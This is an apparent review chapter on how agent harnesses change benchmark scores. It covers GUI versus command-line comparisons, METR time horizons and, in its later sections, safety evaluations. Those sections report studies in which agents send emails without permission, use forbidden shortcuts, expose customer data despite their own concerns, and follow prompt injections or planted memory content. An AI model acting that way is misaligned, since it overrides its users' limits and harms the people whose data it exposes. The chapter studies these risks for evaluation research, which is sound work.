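An agent can also fail when the model chooses the right action but the harness doesn't carry it out correctly on the page. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a screenshot agent that came second in a competition on live websites. All four of its official entries used Claude Opus 4.6, and Han traced many failures to the code between the model and the browser.

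The most damaging fault was the same scaling error as in the blue-mug example. The API reduced the harness's screenshots from 1920 by 1080 pixels to about 1440 by 810, and the harness did not scale the model's coordinates back up, so every click landed at three-quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges. In one task, the model aimed correctly at a checkbox at (284, 396) in the reduced image, but the harness clicked that point on the full-size screen, about 160 pixels from the checkbox's actual position at (379, 528).

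A log of these runs would show an agent repeatedly clicking on empty space, which looks like poor vision or reasoning. Han noticed the fault because none of 1,312 clicks fell to the right of x = 1440 or below y = 810. After the correction, the agent's clicks were within 5 pixels of three targets that it had missed by 122 to 189 pixels.

The corrected version solved 20 of 24 development tasks, including all 8 that the old version had solved. The share of tasks that hit the step limit fell from 67% to 4%. The corrected version also included other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to the coordinates, because misplaced clicks had kept the agent looping.

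Han found similar faults at other points:

- The prompt told the model to end a text entry with a line break to submit it, but the harness never pressed Enter. This affected 22% of the typing actions.
- Browsers draw some dropdown menus outside the page, so the menus never appeared in the screenshot. In one task, the agent clicked the same menu nine times and gave up.
- When a click inside an embedded frame worked, the harness reported that nothing had changed, and the model abandoned the right approach.
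- The model sometimes added stray formatting markers to its replies, and the harness typed them into search boxes. Of the 13 affected runs that Han could score, 12 failed.

Over four submissions in five days, the agent's official score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100. The first submission completed only 79 tasks before the evaluation's time limit, and completing more tasks in later submissions accounts for about 7 of the 26 points gained. Each score comes from one run on live sites, so the change from one submission to the next is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

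The harness did not cause every failure. Han added accurate notes for the model when an action had changed nothing, then tested them on ten tasks in which the agent had been stuck in a loop. The model acknowledged the notes in its reasoning but kept repeating its actions, and the agent still failed all ten tasks.

Some successes of an earlier version of the agent were also doubtful. That version could open any URL directly, and 58% of its correct answers came from shortcuts such as search engines and direct queries to a site's data service. The competition forbids both and requires the agent to work step by step through the site's own pages. A terminal agent like Webwright would probably break these rules, although the same methods are acceptable on Online-Mind2Web.

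Even when all models use the same harness, an error in how it handles coordinates can affect only some of them. In ComponentBench's pixel condition, the Gemini and Qwen models give positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, while the GPT models give actual pixels. The harness has to convert Gemini's (500, 500), for example, to (640, 360) on the 1280-by-720 page. If Guan and colleagues had omitted that conversion, the Gemini and Qwen models would have looked much worse at reading screens than they are.

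## Experiments that give the same task to screen-operating and command-line agents

GUI agents and CLI agents can do many of the same desktop tasks. Their benchmarks usually use different tasks and different checks for success, so the scores don't show which kind of agent works better. In 2026, several teams gave both kinds the same tasks and got conflicting results.

### 440 desktop tasks through two interfaces

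*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares screen-operating and command-line agents on 440 tasks in 18 applications. Both kinds of agent get the same instruction, starting state and verifier, which inspects the final state and passes a run only if every check succeeds. The researchers adapted the tasks from an earlier benchmark, *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026). They rewrote step-by-step instructions to describe only the result, dropped tasks that made sense in only one interface and added others to restore the balance.

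The GUI agents receive screenshots and can click, drag, scroll and type. They are not allowed to open a terminal or a scripting console, even from an application's own menu. The CLI agents use CLI-Anything, an open-source project that provides commands for operating desktop applications. They can use the shell to find and run these commands and to inspect files, but they are not allowed to edit a document, project file or database directly. If no command can do the job, they must declare the task infeasible. These rules are only instructions in the prompts, so a model could break them.

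| Model | Screen | Commands | Time per task, screen | Time per task, commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |
| GPT-5.5 | not run | 48.2% | not run | 188 s |

The best GUI agent passed 59.1% of the tasks and the best CLI agent 48.2%. The standard error of this 10.9-point difference would be only about 3.3 points even if results in the two interfaces were unrelated. But the GUI agent used GPT-5.4 and the CLI agent used the newer GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 might also have beaten GPT-5.4 on the screen, in which case the difference understates the screen's advantage in this experiment. The three models that ran in both interfaces scored 24 to 35 points higher with the screen. The harness also changed with the interface, since the CLI agents ran in Codex or Claude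 Code.

GPT-5.5 solved 105 more tasks with commands than GPT-5.4 did, about half of them in LibreOffice's word processor, spreadsheet and presentation programs. GPT-5.5 may have found commands that the other models missed or interpreted the ban on direct edits less strictly.

### Where each side fails

Zhou and colleagues read 80 randomly chosen failures from each of the two best agents. They traced 75 of the CLI agent's 80 failures to the commands, which either lacked a needed operation or didn't work as documented. In one task, the agent had to relabel four objects in a file from FreeCAD, a program for technical drawing. The command it ran treated the file as if it were in CLI-Anything's own format and crashed. The agent found no other command for the job and declared the task infeasible.

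The GUI agent failed 49 times because it didn't carry out the right sequence of steps, such as when it skipped a confirmation or stopped too soon. In the other 31 cases, it couldn't find the right control. It also sometimes failed to check its work. In one run, it created three audio labels at the correct times, went through an export dialog and reported that it had finished, but the exported file didn't exist.

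Using the same verifier for both agents can still favour one interface. One task asked the agent to add a sphere in FreeCAD and label it "Planet". FreeCAD gives a new sphere created from the menu the internal name "Sphere", and the verifier searched for that name. The CLI agent failed every check on the sphere because it had used "Planet" as the internal name too. The instruction never mentioned the internal name, and a GUI agent using the menu would have got it right automatically.

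### Adding the missing commands

To measure how much the missing commands mattered, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the verifier's code with the commands' code. The original commands could reliably produce the required state for only 37.6% of the verifier's checks. GPT-5.5 then added and repaired commands until tests confirmed that they could satisfy every check.

With the enlarged command set, GPT-5.5 passed 69.3% of the tasks, up from 48.2%, and took slightly less time. Zhou and colleagues treat the 69.3% as an upper bound because, during the repairs, GPT-5.5 could see which properties the verifiers would read, and the researchers then tested it on tasks that used the same checks. A developer would not normally have that information, so their command set would probably have more gaps. The bound applies to this model on these tasks, not to CLI agents in general. GPT-5.5 still failed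 30.7% of the tasks even though the commands could satisfy every check, and a stronger model might fail fewer.

Help made much less difference for the GUI agent. On 176 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 instructions that spelled out the menus and dialogs to use. It finished about a fifth faster but solved only 106 tasks, up from 105. Most of its failures on these tasks therefore weren't caused by not knowing the procedure.

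The results vary greatly with the type of work. The number of tasks of each type follows from the published percentages.

| Type of work | Tasks | GPT-5.4, screen | GPT-5.5, original commands | GPT-5.5, added commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 51 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Audio | 49 | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 49 | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Technical drawing and 3D | 49 | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
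| Graphics debugging | 41 | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Documents | 39 | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Video and streaming | 38 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 36 | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Presentations | 32 | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Communication | 20 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Game development | 19 | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Web | 17 | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |

CLI agents did better than GUI agents on visual design tasks even before the repairs, although this kind of work seems suited to a GUI. Many of these tasks require a diagram with particular boxes, labels and connections, which an agent can create by name with commands. In one task, the agent had to draw a four-page diagram in draw.io. Every CLI agent succeeded, while the GUI agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing.

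The added commands helped most with notes and references and with communication. They didn't help with web tasks, where GPT-5.5 solved 6 of 17 with and without them, while the GUI agent solved 15. The declines of three tasks in documents and two in spreadsheets could easily be chance.

### OSWorld tasks without a screen

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a GUI agent and a CLI agent, both using GPT-5.5, on OSWorld, a benchmark for GUI agents. The GUI agent saw screenshots and used the mouse and keyboard. The CLI agent never saw the screen and worked only through the shell and code, including code that controlled the browser. The CLI agent solved 79.1% of the tasks and the GUI agent 77.3%, a difference of about six tasks. The CLI agent averaged 14.3 model calls per task, while the GUI agent averaged 29.0 turns.

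These scores come from a GPT-5.5 judge, not from OSWorld's verifier. The judge could read each task's official criteria and inspect the machine, and it passed a run if the agent had achieved what the user wanted by any route. OSWorld's verifier sometimes checks for a particular application state, which an agent may never produce if it edits the file directly. Li and colleagues report that the judge credited real successes that the official verifier missed in LibreOffice and in tasks that span several applications, and that it rejected some image edits the verifier had wrongly accepted. They checked the judge's decisions by hand, but the scores might not be so close under the official verifier.

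The two agents differed most in the image editor GIMP. The CLI agent solved 57.7% of OSWorld's 26 GIMP tasks and the GUI agent 42.3%, a difference of four tasks. In LibreOffice's word processor, the GUI agent solved two more tasks than the CLI agent.

### One agent with both interfaces

If commands work about as well as the screen, an agent with both might do better than an agent with only one. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Universe*, ran six models on 244 OSWorld tasks, first with the screen alone and then with commands as well, and scored the results with OSWorld's official verifier. The version with commands also gave the model the location of the task's input file, a small extra advantage.

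| Model | Screen only | Screen and commands | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 68.0% | 3 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 55.7% | 59.0% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.7% | 54.5% | 2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 40.6% | 43.3% | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.7% | 24.6% | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained by the researchers | 23.4% | 40.2% | 41 |

The first five models gained 1 to 3 points, and chance could explain any one of these gains. The result for EvoCUA-8B is also doubtful, because its scores in the eight applications add up to only 82 solved tasks (33.6%) with both interfaces, which would be a loss of 7 points.

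The sixth model gained 16.8 points. Shi and colleagues had trained it on 4,923 successful runs in which another model combined the screen with commands. The scores by application again add up to a lower total, 93 tasks instead of 98, but the gain is large either way.

Much of that gain seems to depend on practice with the tested applications. The full version was trained on 16 applications, including the eight in the OSWorld test. The researchers also trained a version on only the other eight. Of 189 tasks in Chrome, GIMP and the three LibreOffice programs, the untrained model solved 43, the version trained on the other eight applications solved 46, and the full version solved 64. All three had access to both interfaces.

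WeaveBench consists of 114 tasks that Li and colleagues selected because each requires both the screen and commands. In one, the agent plays a desktop game to find a bug and then fixes the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 35.1% of the tasks with both interfaces, 3.5% with commands alone and 1.8% with the screen alone. Because every task requires both, low scores with one interface were almost inevitable. The screen-only score also partly reflects context management, because the screenshots filled the model's context window before it could finish.

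Even with the same screen tools, the choice of harness made an unusually large difference on these tasks:

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex CLI | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Each model did best in its developer's harness and worst in the rival developer's. If 30% of the results flipped between runs, the standard error of a difference would be about 5 points, so chance can't explain the gaps of 20 and 28 points between those two harnesses. Opus leads by 26 points when both models run in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 leads by 22 in Codex, and they nearly tie in OpenClaw.

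### What an OSWorld score measures

An agent that receives only screenshots and can only use the mouse and keyboard has to work through the screen, so its OSWorld score still measures screen use, along with the planning and knowledge that the tasks require. The score of an agent that also has a shell may not measure screen use, because the near-tie that Li and colleagues found means that most OSWorld tasks don't force such an agent to look at the screen.

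An agent with access to a screen may not use it. Shi and colleagues built a separate benchmark of 160 tasks intended to require both the screen and the command line. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, 0.768 out of 1, and used commands for every recorded action. However, counting calls to each tool can understate how much an agent uses the screen. In WeaveBench, GPT-5.5 often took screenshots and moved the mouse by running scripts from the shell. Screen operations made up 33.9% of its actions by tool name, but 62.9% when Li and colleagues counted these scripts.

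OSWorld also leaves much of the interface to whoever runs it. The original 2024 benchmark lets a harness provide a screenshot, an accessibility tree, both, or a screenshot with Set-of-Marks labels, and these choices can matter as much on a desktop as in a browser. The way models act also varies. Claude models and OpenAI's computer-use models usually call their developers' native tools, while many other models write short pieces of Python that OSWorld runs on the test machine. This code controls the mouse and keyboard through the pyautogui library, but unless the harness restricts it, it can also open and edit files directly, which a tool limited to clicking and typing can't do.

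A model without a native tool may have to write its actions in an unfamiliar format. Gemini 3 Flash had no built-in desktop actions in the OpenComputer harness, so Wei and colleagues told it to use the Qwen models' format. Gemini solved 16.4% of the 1,000 tasks, while GPT-5.4 solved 68.3%. In ComponentBench's pixel condition, which tests short web tasks, Gemini scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4. The longer desktop tasks may explain Gemini's poor result in OpenComputer, but the borrowed format could also have contributed.

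Formats also affect how much an agent can do within a step budget. GPT-5.4 often combined several operations in one step and needed 19.0 steps per OpenComputer task, compared with 31.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The same model can have different OSWorld scores in two tests even when it works only through the screen in both. On the eight applications that Shi and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% in their test and about 76% in the test by Li and colleagues. Almost all of the difference comes from Chrome, where it scored 32.6% and 70.2%. On the other seven applications, it scored about 75% and 77%.

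The low Chrome scores probably have little to do with GPT-5.5's ability to use a browser. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, every model scored between 24% and 39% on Chrome tasks, while spreadsheet scores ranged from 9% to 91%. Websites that blocked the agents, or official checks that no longer matched the sites, could have lowered every model's Chrome score.

### Why the better interface changes from study to study

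The rules on shortcuts explain part of the disagreement. In OpenComputer, Wei and colleagues compared the two interfaces on 343 tasks from 14 applications that they considered suitable for commands. Their CLI agent could use CLI-Anything, but could also write Python scripts and edit files directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 73.0% of the tasks through the screen and 67.2% through the command line. The 5.8-point gap is 20 tasks, about twice the standard error if the two interfaces gave different results on a quarter of the tasks. The CLI agent took 141 seconds per task, and the screen agent took 622.

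In *GUI vs. CLI*, which banned direct edits, the same model scored 24 points lower with the screen and 42 points lower with commands. Harder tasks and less detailed instructions could have lowered both scores. The ban is a likely reason the command-line score fell further, although Wei and colleagues had also removed the applications least suited to commands.

WeaveBench has a stricter rule for some tasks, which the agent must complete in a specified way. One task asked the agent to reorder the sections of a document using a particular panel in LibreOffice Writer and to provide screenshots of the panel in use. The agent instead unpacked the document, rearranged the text in the file and staged the screenshots, and it scored zero. Editing the file would have been a legitimate and efficient solution if the task had asked only for the sections in a new order.

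Task selection can reverse the result. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Android phones and assembled 45 tasks that are hard to do through a phone's screen, such as deleting every installation file in a folder or finding out who sent a text message during yesterday's meetings. The CLI agents used the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that gives text access to a phone's files, databases and system services. Across three versions of each task, the CLI agents solved 60.7% to 68.9% and the GUI agents 22.2% to 33.3%.

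The CLI agents used large models such as Claude Opus 4.7, while the GUI agents were open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. But Gu and colleagues also ran the same six agents on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks designed for the screen. There, the three GUI agents averaged 65%, and the three CLI agents, using plain shell commands, averaged 59%. On the 45 new tasks, the GUI agents averaged 28% and the CLI agents 65%. Each agent used the same model on both sets of tasks, so the change of tasks reversed the lead. The results on the 45 tasks show that commands suit certain jobs, but not how often phone users need those jobs done.

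Even in the carefully balanced task set of *GUI vs. CLI*, the better interface depended on the type of work. In the five types where the original commands did at least as well as the screen, GPT-5.5 solved 65% of 196 tasks with commands and GPT-5.4 solved 54% with the screen. On the other 244 tasks, they solved 34% and 63%, respectively. Grouping the types of work by their results exaggerates the contrast, but a benchmark with more technical drawing and fewer audio tasks would have had a much smaller overall gap.

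The remaining factor is how much of an application's functionality the commands cover. Business software often has an application programming interface (API) that lets other programs do most of what a user can do on the screen. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 729 tasks in three such systems. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which makes one of the three systems. Their terminal agents called the APIs directly, while the browser agents received accessibility trees and screenshots.

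| Model | Browser | Terminal | Cost per task, browser | Cost per task, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | 78.7% | $3.97 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | 73.5% | $0.43 | $0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 72.7% | $3.29 | $0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 77.5% | $0.69 | $0.09 |

For three of the models, accuracy with the two interfaces is within about a point, and the terminal is two to six times cheaper. Only Gemini shows a clear difference in accuracy, and it does better with the terminal.

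A third kind of agent, which could use only ready-made tools for each system, solved 33% to 39% of the tasks. It did worst on ServiceNow, where it solved 12% to 19% despite having 83 tools, because many tasks required something that none of the tools could do. On ERPNext, it had only seven tools, but they could create, read and change any kind of record, and it solved 56% to 69%. When Bechard and colleagues gave the agent a single general tool for calling the API, it closed most of its gap with the terminal agent.

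The APIs had gaps too. Ten ServiceNow tasks required an administrator to act as another user, a switch that a browser agent can make in two clicks. The terminal agent failed all ten. It sent what looked like the right request and received a success code, but nothing changed, because the system stores that setting in the browser's cookies.

An agent with both a terminal and a browser could do these tasks, but overall it scored 81.4% with Opus 4.6, only slightly more than with either interface alone, and 72.0% with Sonnet 4.6, slightly less. Having both interfaces helps only if the model chooses well between them, and on ServiceNow, Sonnet used the browser for 82% of its actions, including jobs that the terminal handled faster.

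In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026), Aggarwal and Welleck removed the difference in coverage by building the software themselves. Their four programs let an agent move through a virtual building, ask a guide for directions, or mark objects in a 3D scan or a video. They compared a screen version and a text-command version of each program, using the same model and the same underlying operations.

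Agents scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher with the screen than with commands in two of the programs, and 1.2 and 4.0 points lower in the other two. Aggarwal and Welleck give no margins of error, and their tasks are very different from ordinary office work. But the small gaps fit the evidence from the enterprise systems, where agents also got similar results with the screen and a broad API. Most desktop applications don't offer every operation both on screen and as a command, so a comparison on them also tests how complete the commands are.

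## Safety and risk evaluations run in different harnesses

Developers and outside testers use agent evaluations to judge whether a model is safe to release, but the harness can make the results misleading in two ways. A weak harness can make a model look less capable than it is in a test for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems. Good results in a test of behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, may not hold in another setting. For example, a model that behaves well in a chat window may still cause harm when it has a shell or a browser.

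Testers want the highest score any reasonable harness can produce when they measure a dangerous capability, but when they measure behaviour they need results from the harness people will actually use.

### Elicitation and METR's time horizons

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for instance by improving its prompts, tools or harness, or by raising its token budget. A model that solves a task without outside help has the ability to do it, but one that fails may only have had a poor harness, so a score is best read as a lower bound on its ability. Starace cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

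METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, estimates time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to Starace, METR treats its published horizons as lower bounds, and in its original study it spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models and less on the others.

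METR normally uses two general harnesses, the simple ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, an adviser first suggests a strategy, several calls to the model propose actions, other calls rate them, and the harness carries out the best one. Critics suspected that commercial coding products would do better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared new runs of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with existing runs in ReAct, and new runs of GPT-5 in Codex with existing runs in Triframe.

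Neither product harness clearly raised the estimate. The comparison uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results and recalculates both horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe probably did slightly better, but the difference is not statistically significant.

Some of METR's choices favoured the products. The researcher looked for technical faults in tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than the default harness, and rescored correct answers that the grader had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks. METR also tried raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, but this barely changed the preliminary estimate. The choice of default harness probably put the products at a disadvantage, because each was compared with whichever of METR's two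 harnesses seemed to suit its model better. Early measurements suggested that Opus does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe.

One reason the products gained nothing may be that people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work, whereas METR's agents work alone. In the logs, GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though there was no user. Opus in Claude Code once judged its solution poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway.

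The estimates are imprecise, so a near-tie does not rule out a moderate gain. In a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone who appears to work at METR agrees that the confidence intervals are large and adds that the horizon of the newer Claude Opus 4.6 is too long for METR to measure accurately. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may suit Codex better.

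### Refusals in chat and on the screen

The 2024 BrowserART study used 100 harmful browser tasks to test whether refusals carry over from chat to browser agents. Models that refused such requests in chat often attempted them when they controlled a browser.

Anthropic has since reported a similar weakness in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report published with the model. Anthropic says that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to harmful misuse when they operated a graphical interface. Opus 4.6 also took risky steps without permission, such as sending emails to finish a task, both when coding and when using a graphical interface. Changing the prompt reduced this behaviour in coding but not in graphical interfaces, so a fix that works in one harness may fail in another.

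Other system cards isolate the effect of a prompt more directly. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat site, claude.ai, made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did without a system prompt. In September 2026, Anthropic reported the same for Claude Mythos 5.1.

### The same risks in five coding harnesses

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence on behaviour. It kept the safety tasks fixed and changed the harness. Each of its 212 tasks is an ordinary software job with a built-in risk. In one, the agent has to merge a code change, but a required check has failed and the agent may not alter the protection settings. Merging anyway counts as harm. A program checks files, logs and other records for evidence of harm, so no model has to judge it.

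An agent can also avoid harm because it is too weak to do the job. Feng and colleagues therefore give each task a harmless twin. In the twin of the merge task, the check passes and the agent may go ahead. They ran each pair four times and counted a risk task only if the agent completed its twin all four times. The harm rate is the share of those tasks on which at least one of the four risk runs caused harm:

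| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | not run | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2% | not run | 52.8% | 50.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | not run | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |

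GLM-5.3 caused harm on 58 of 204 eligible tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 157 of 204 in Codex. It completed the same share of twins in both harnesses, so a difference in ability does not explain the gap. GLM was 32 points safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in mini-SWE-agent but 13 points less safe in Codex.

GLM is an outlier, though. For the other ten models in the study, the safest and least safe harnesses differ by 6 to 15 points. Part of that gap is chance, since the variation between repeated runs suggests that five equally safe harnesses would typically span about 4 points. No harness is safest for every model. For example, Qwen3.8-Max is least safe in Claude Code, where Opus 4.8 is safest.

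Feng and colleagues suggest that some harness prompts lead a model to act despite its own concerns. Codex's prompt instructs the model to continue until the request is fully resolved, while mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no such instruction. In one Codex run, the user asked Kimi K3 to let anyone download internal support files. The model noted that this would expose customer data and considered pausing, but decided that the instruction to work autonomously didn't allow it to pause, and published the change. In another run with the same model and harness, it decided that the instruction did not override its judgement on safety, and stopped.

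This explanation fits GLM's high harm rate in Codex but not all of its results. GLM's harm rate is 17 points higher in Pi than in mini-SWE-agent, although neither harness includes an instruction to persist. The harnesses also request different amounts of reasoning, and mini-SWE-agent sets GLM's temperature to 0 while the other four leave it to the provider. To isolate the effect of the persistence instruction, an experimenter would have to remove it from Codex and change nothing else.

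The scoring rule matters about as much as a typical change of harness. Averaged over all the pairs, a single run causes harm on 46.0% of eligible tasks, and at least one of four runs does so on 55.0%. Feng and colleagues switched off the permission checks in Claude Code and the approvals and sandbox in Codex, so these rates do not apply to either product with these protections on.

### Attacks that outlast a task

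*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a risk that depends heavily on the harness. An attacker plants content in something the harness keeps, such as its memory or a session summary, and the content may take effect when a user later makes a harmless request. In each of the benchmark's 328 cases, an agent scores 100 if it never touches the planted content and 0 if the attack is carried out in full, with intermediate scores between them.

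GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 62.3 in Codex and 39.4 in Claude Code, and attacks succeeded in 4.0% of cases in Codex and 16.9% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole 22.9-point gap to the harness. But Feng and colleagues chose not to test GPT models in Claude Code because it does not return the models' encrypted reasoning to them on later calls. When they checked 12 blocks of encrypted reasoning from GPT-5.5, Claude Code had resent none. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have lost access to its earlier reasoning at every step. That would still be an effect of the harness, but it would come from a poor match between two companies' products and would not apply to a Claude model in Claude Code.

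A model's scores on particular types of cases can differ between harnesses even when its averages are similar. Kimi K3 averaged 43.3 in its developer's harness, Kimi Code, and 44.5 in Hermes Agent, although the two did not support all the same cases. On the 30 cases about session summaries, it scored 60.0 in Kimi Code and 30.0 in Hermes Agent. Each case ran only once, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

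### Refusals, steps and mismatched models

Counting refusals can miss a harness effect. In *ANCHOR* (2026), an automated auditor asked agents for help with harmful projects. No model refused in either Claude Code or OpenClaw, but several models scored higher for potential catastrophic harm in OpenClaw. GLM-4.5, for example, scored 60.7 in Claude Code and 71.0 in OpenClaw. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports that computer-use agents built on separate frameworks generally attempted about 95% or more of harmful tasks, whichever model they used, while Claude models that operated the computer directly attempted far fewer.

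The number of steps in a test can reverse the safety ranking of harnesses. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested one older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on attacks spread over several steps. After the first step, Claude Code had the highest harm rate, at 33.5%, followed by OpenClaw at 29.9% and IFlow at 23.5%. But Claude Code's peak rate was the lowest of the three, at 48.3%, compared with 68.1% for OpenClaw and 72.1% for IFlow.

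Other comparisons change the model along with the harness. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of malicious instructions hidden in code repositories, Claude Code was the most resistant setup, but it ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 while the others ran GPT models. In the study's one comparison that used the same model in two harnesses, GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable in Codex than in OpenCode.

### When the harness changes the question

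Many safety benchmarks consist of questions rather than agent tasks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a preregistered study, tested six models on four such benchmarks, which cover bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and in three harnesses. The average share of safe answers was 75.9% for direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% when a second call criticised the first answer. It fell to 68.6% with map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

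The near-zero effect of ReAct is weak evidence about real agents. The model had only a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. It used a tool in about a quarter of the runs, and the rest were close to ordinary model calls.

The map-reduce result is partly due to how it was measured. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the calls that answered the separate parts rarely saw the options. In a related experiment, five models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7% of the time when the questions had options and 53.3% when they did not, although the two formats were also scored differently. The averages again combine opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

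### Prompt injection by setting

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, such as a web page or a file. Anthropic reports how often these attacks succeed in each setting. The table shows Anthropic's May 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, as the share of single attempts that succeeded:

| Setting | Source of attacks | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
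|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automated attacker | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Computer use | Automated attacker | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Browser | Professional testers | 31.5% | 0.5% |

Without safeguards, the browser looks more than four times as risky as the other settings, but with them it looks the safest. These results don't isolate the effect of the harness, because almost everything else changes too. The computer-use test has 14 cases, while the browser test has 129. The browser figures count only attacks that the model saw, and Anthropic designs safeguards for particular settings.

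Comparisons within a setting are more reliable because the model and the test stay the same. The safeguards stopped nearly all the attacks in the browser but made little difference to a persistent attacker in computer use. Given 200 attempts per case, the attacker succeeded in 50.0% of computer-use cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a difference of one case.

The setting also affects which model looks safer. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.7 to single attack attempts in computer use (7.14% vs. 0.46%), but less vulnerable in the browser (31.5% vs. 40.0%). The testers had developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, which probably made that model look worse.

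Earlier figures for Opus 4.6 show an even larger contrast. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in a coding environment in 200 attempts, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded on a graphical screen without safeguards. The two settings also differ in the task and in where an attacker can hide instructions, although the article calls it the same attack.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful browser attacks against the newer Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Opus 4.8 had already reached zero with safeguards on and thinking off. If the scenarios are independent, the true success rate against Opus 5 could still be about 2%, and new attacks aimed at it might succeed more often.

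Readers can rarely make even these rough comparisons for other companies' models. VentureBeat compared safety documents in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for four settings, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

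## The case for controlled comparisons, and how to design one

Most published agent scores come from one model in one harness, but readers use them to compare models. Two position papers from 2026 argue that this practice is unsound and propose different remedies.

### Two proposals

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that agent scores on long tasks can't support a comparison of models unless the evaluator discloses the harness. They accept either a common harness for every model or a factorial design, in which every model runs in every harness, with at least two of each. In both designs, the evaluator publishes a "harness card" describing the execution environment, tools, context management, control loop, logging, output checks and permissions. The card's minimum fields omit the API provider, the machine's memory and the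 total token budget, although each can change a score by several points.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, propose one harness specification for all benchmarks as well as all models. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks, tools and success criteria. The paper lists harness differences unrelated to a model's ability. One benchmark's prompt is about 200 words long, while a general-purpose harness's is about 2,000. A strict parser rejects a tool call with a stray comma that a lenient one would accept. Each release of the framework would have a version number, and evaluators would not compare scores across versions.

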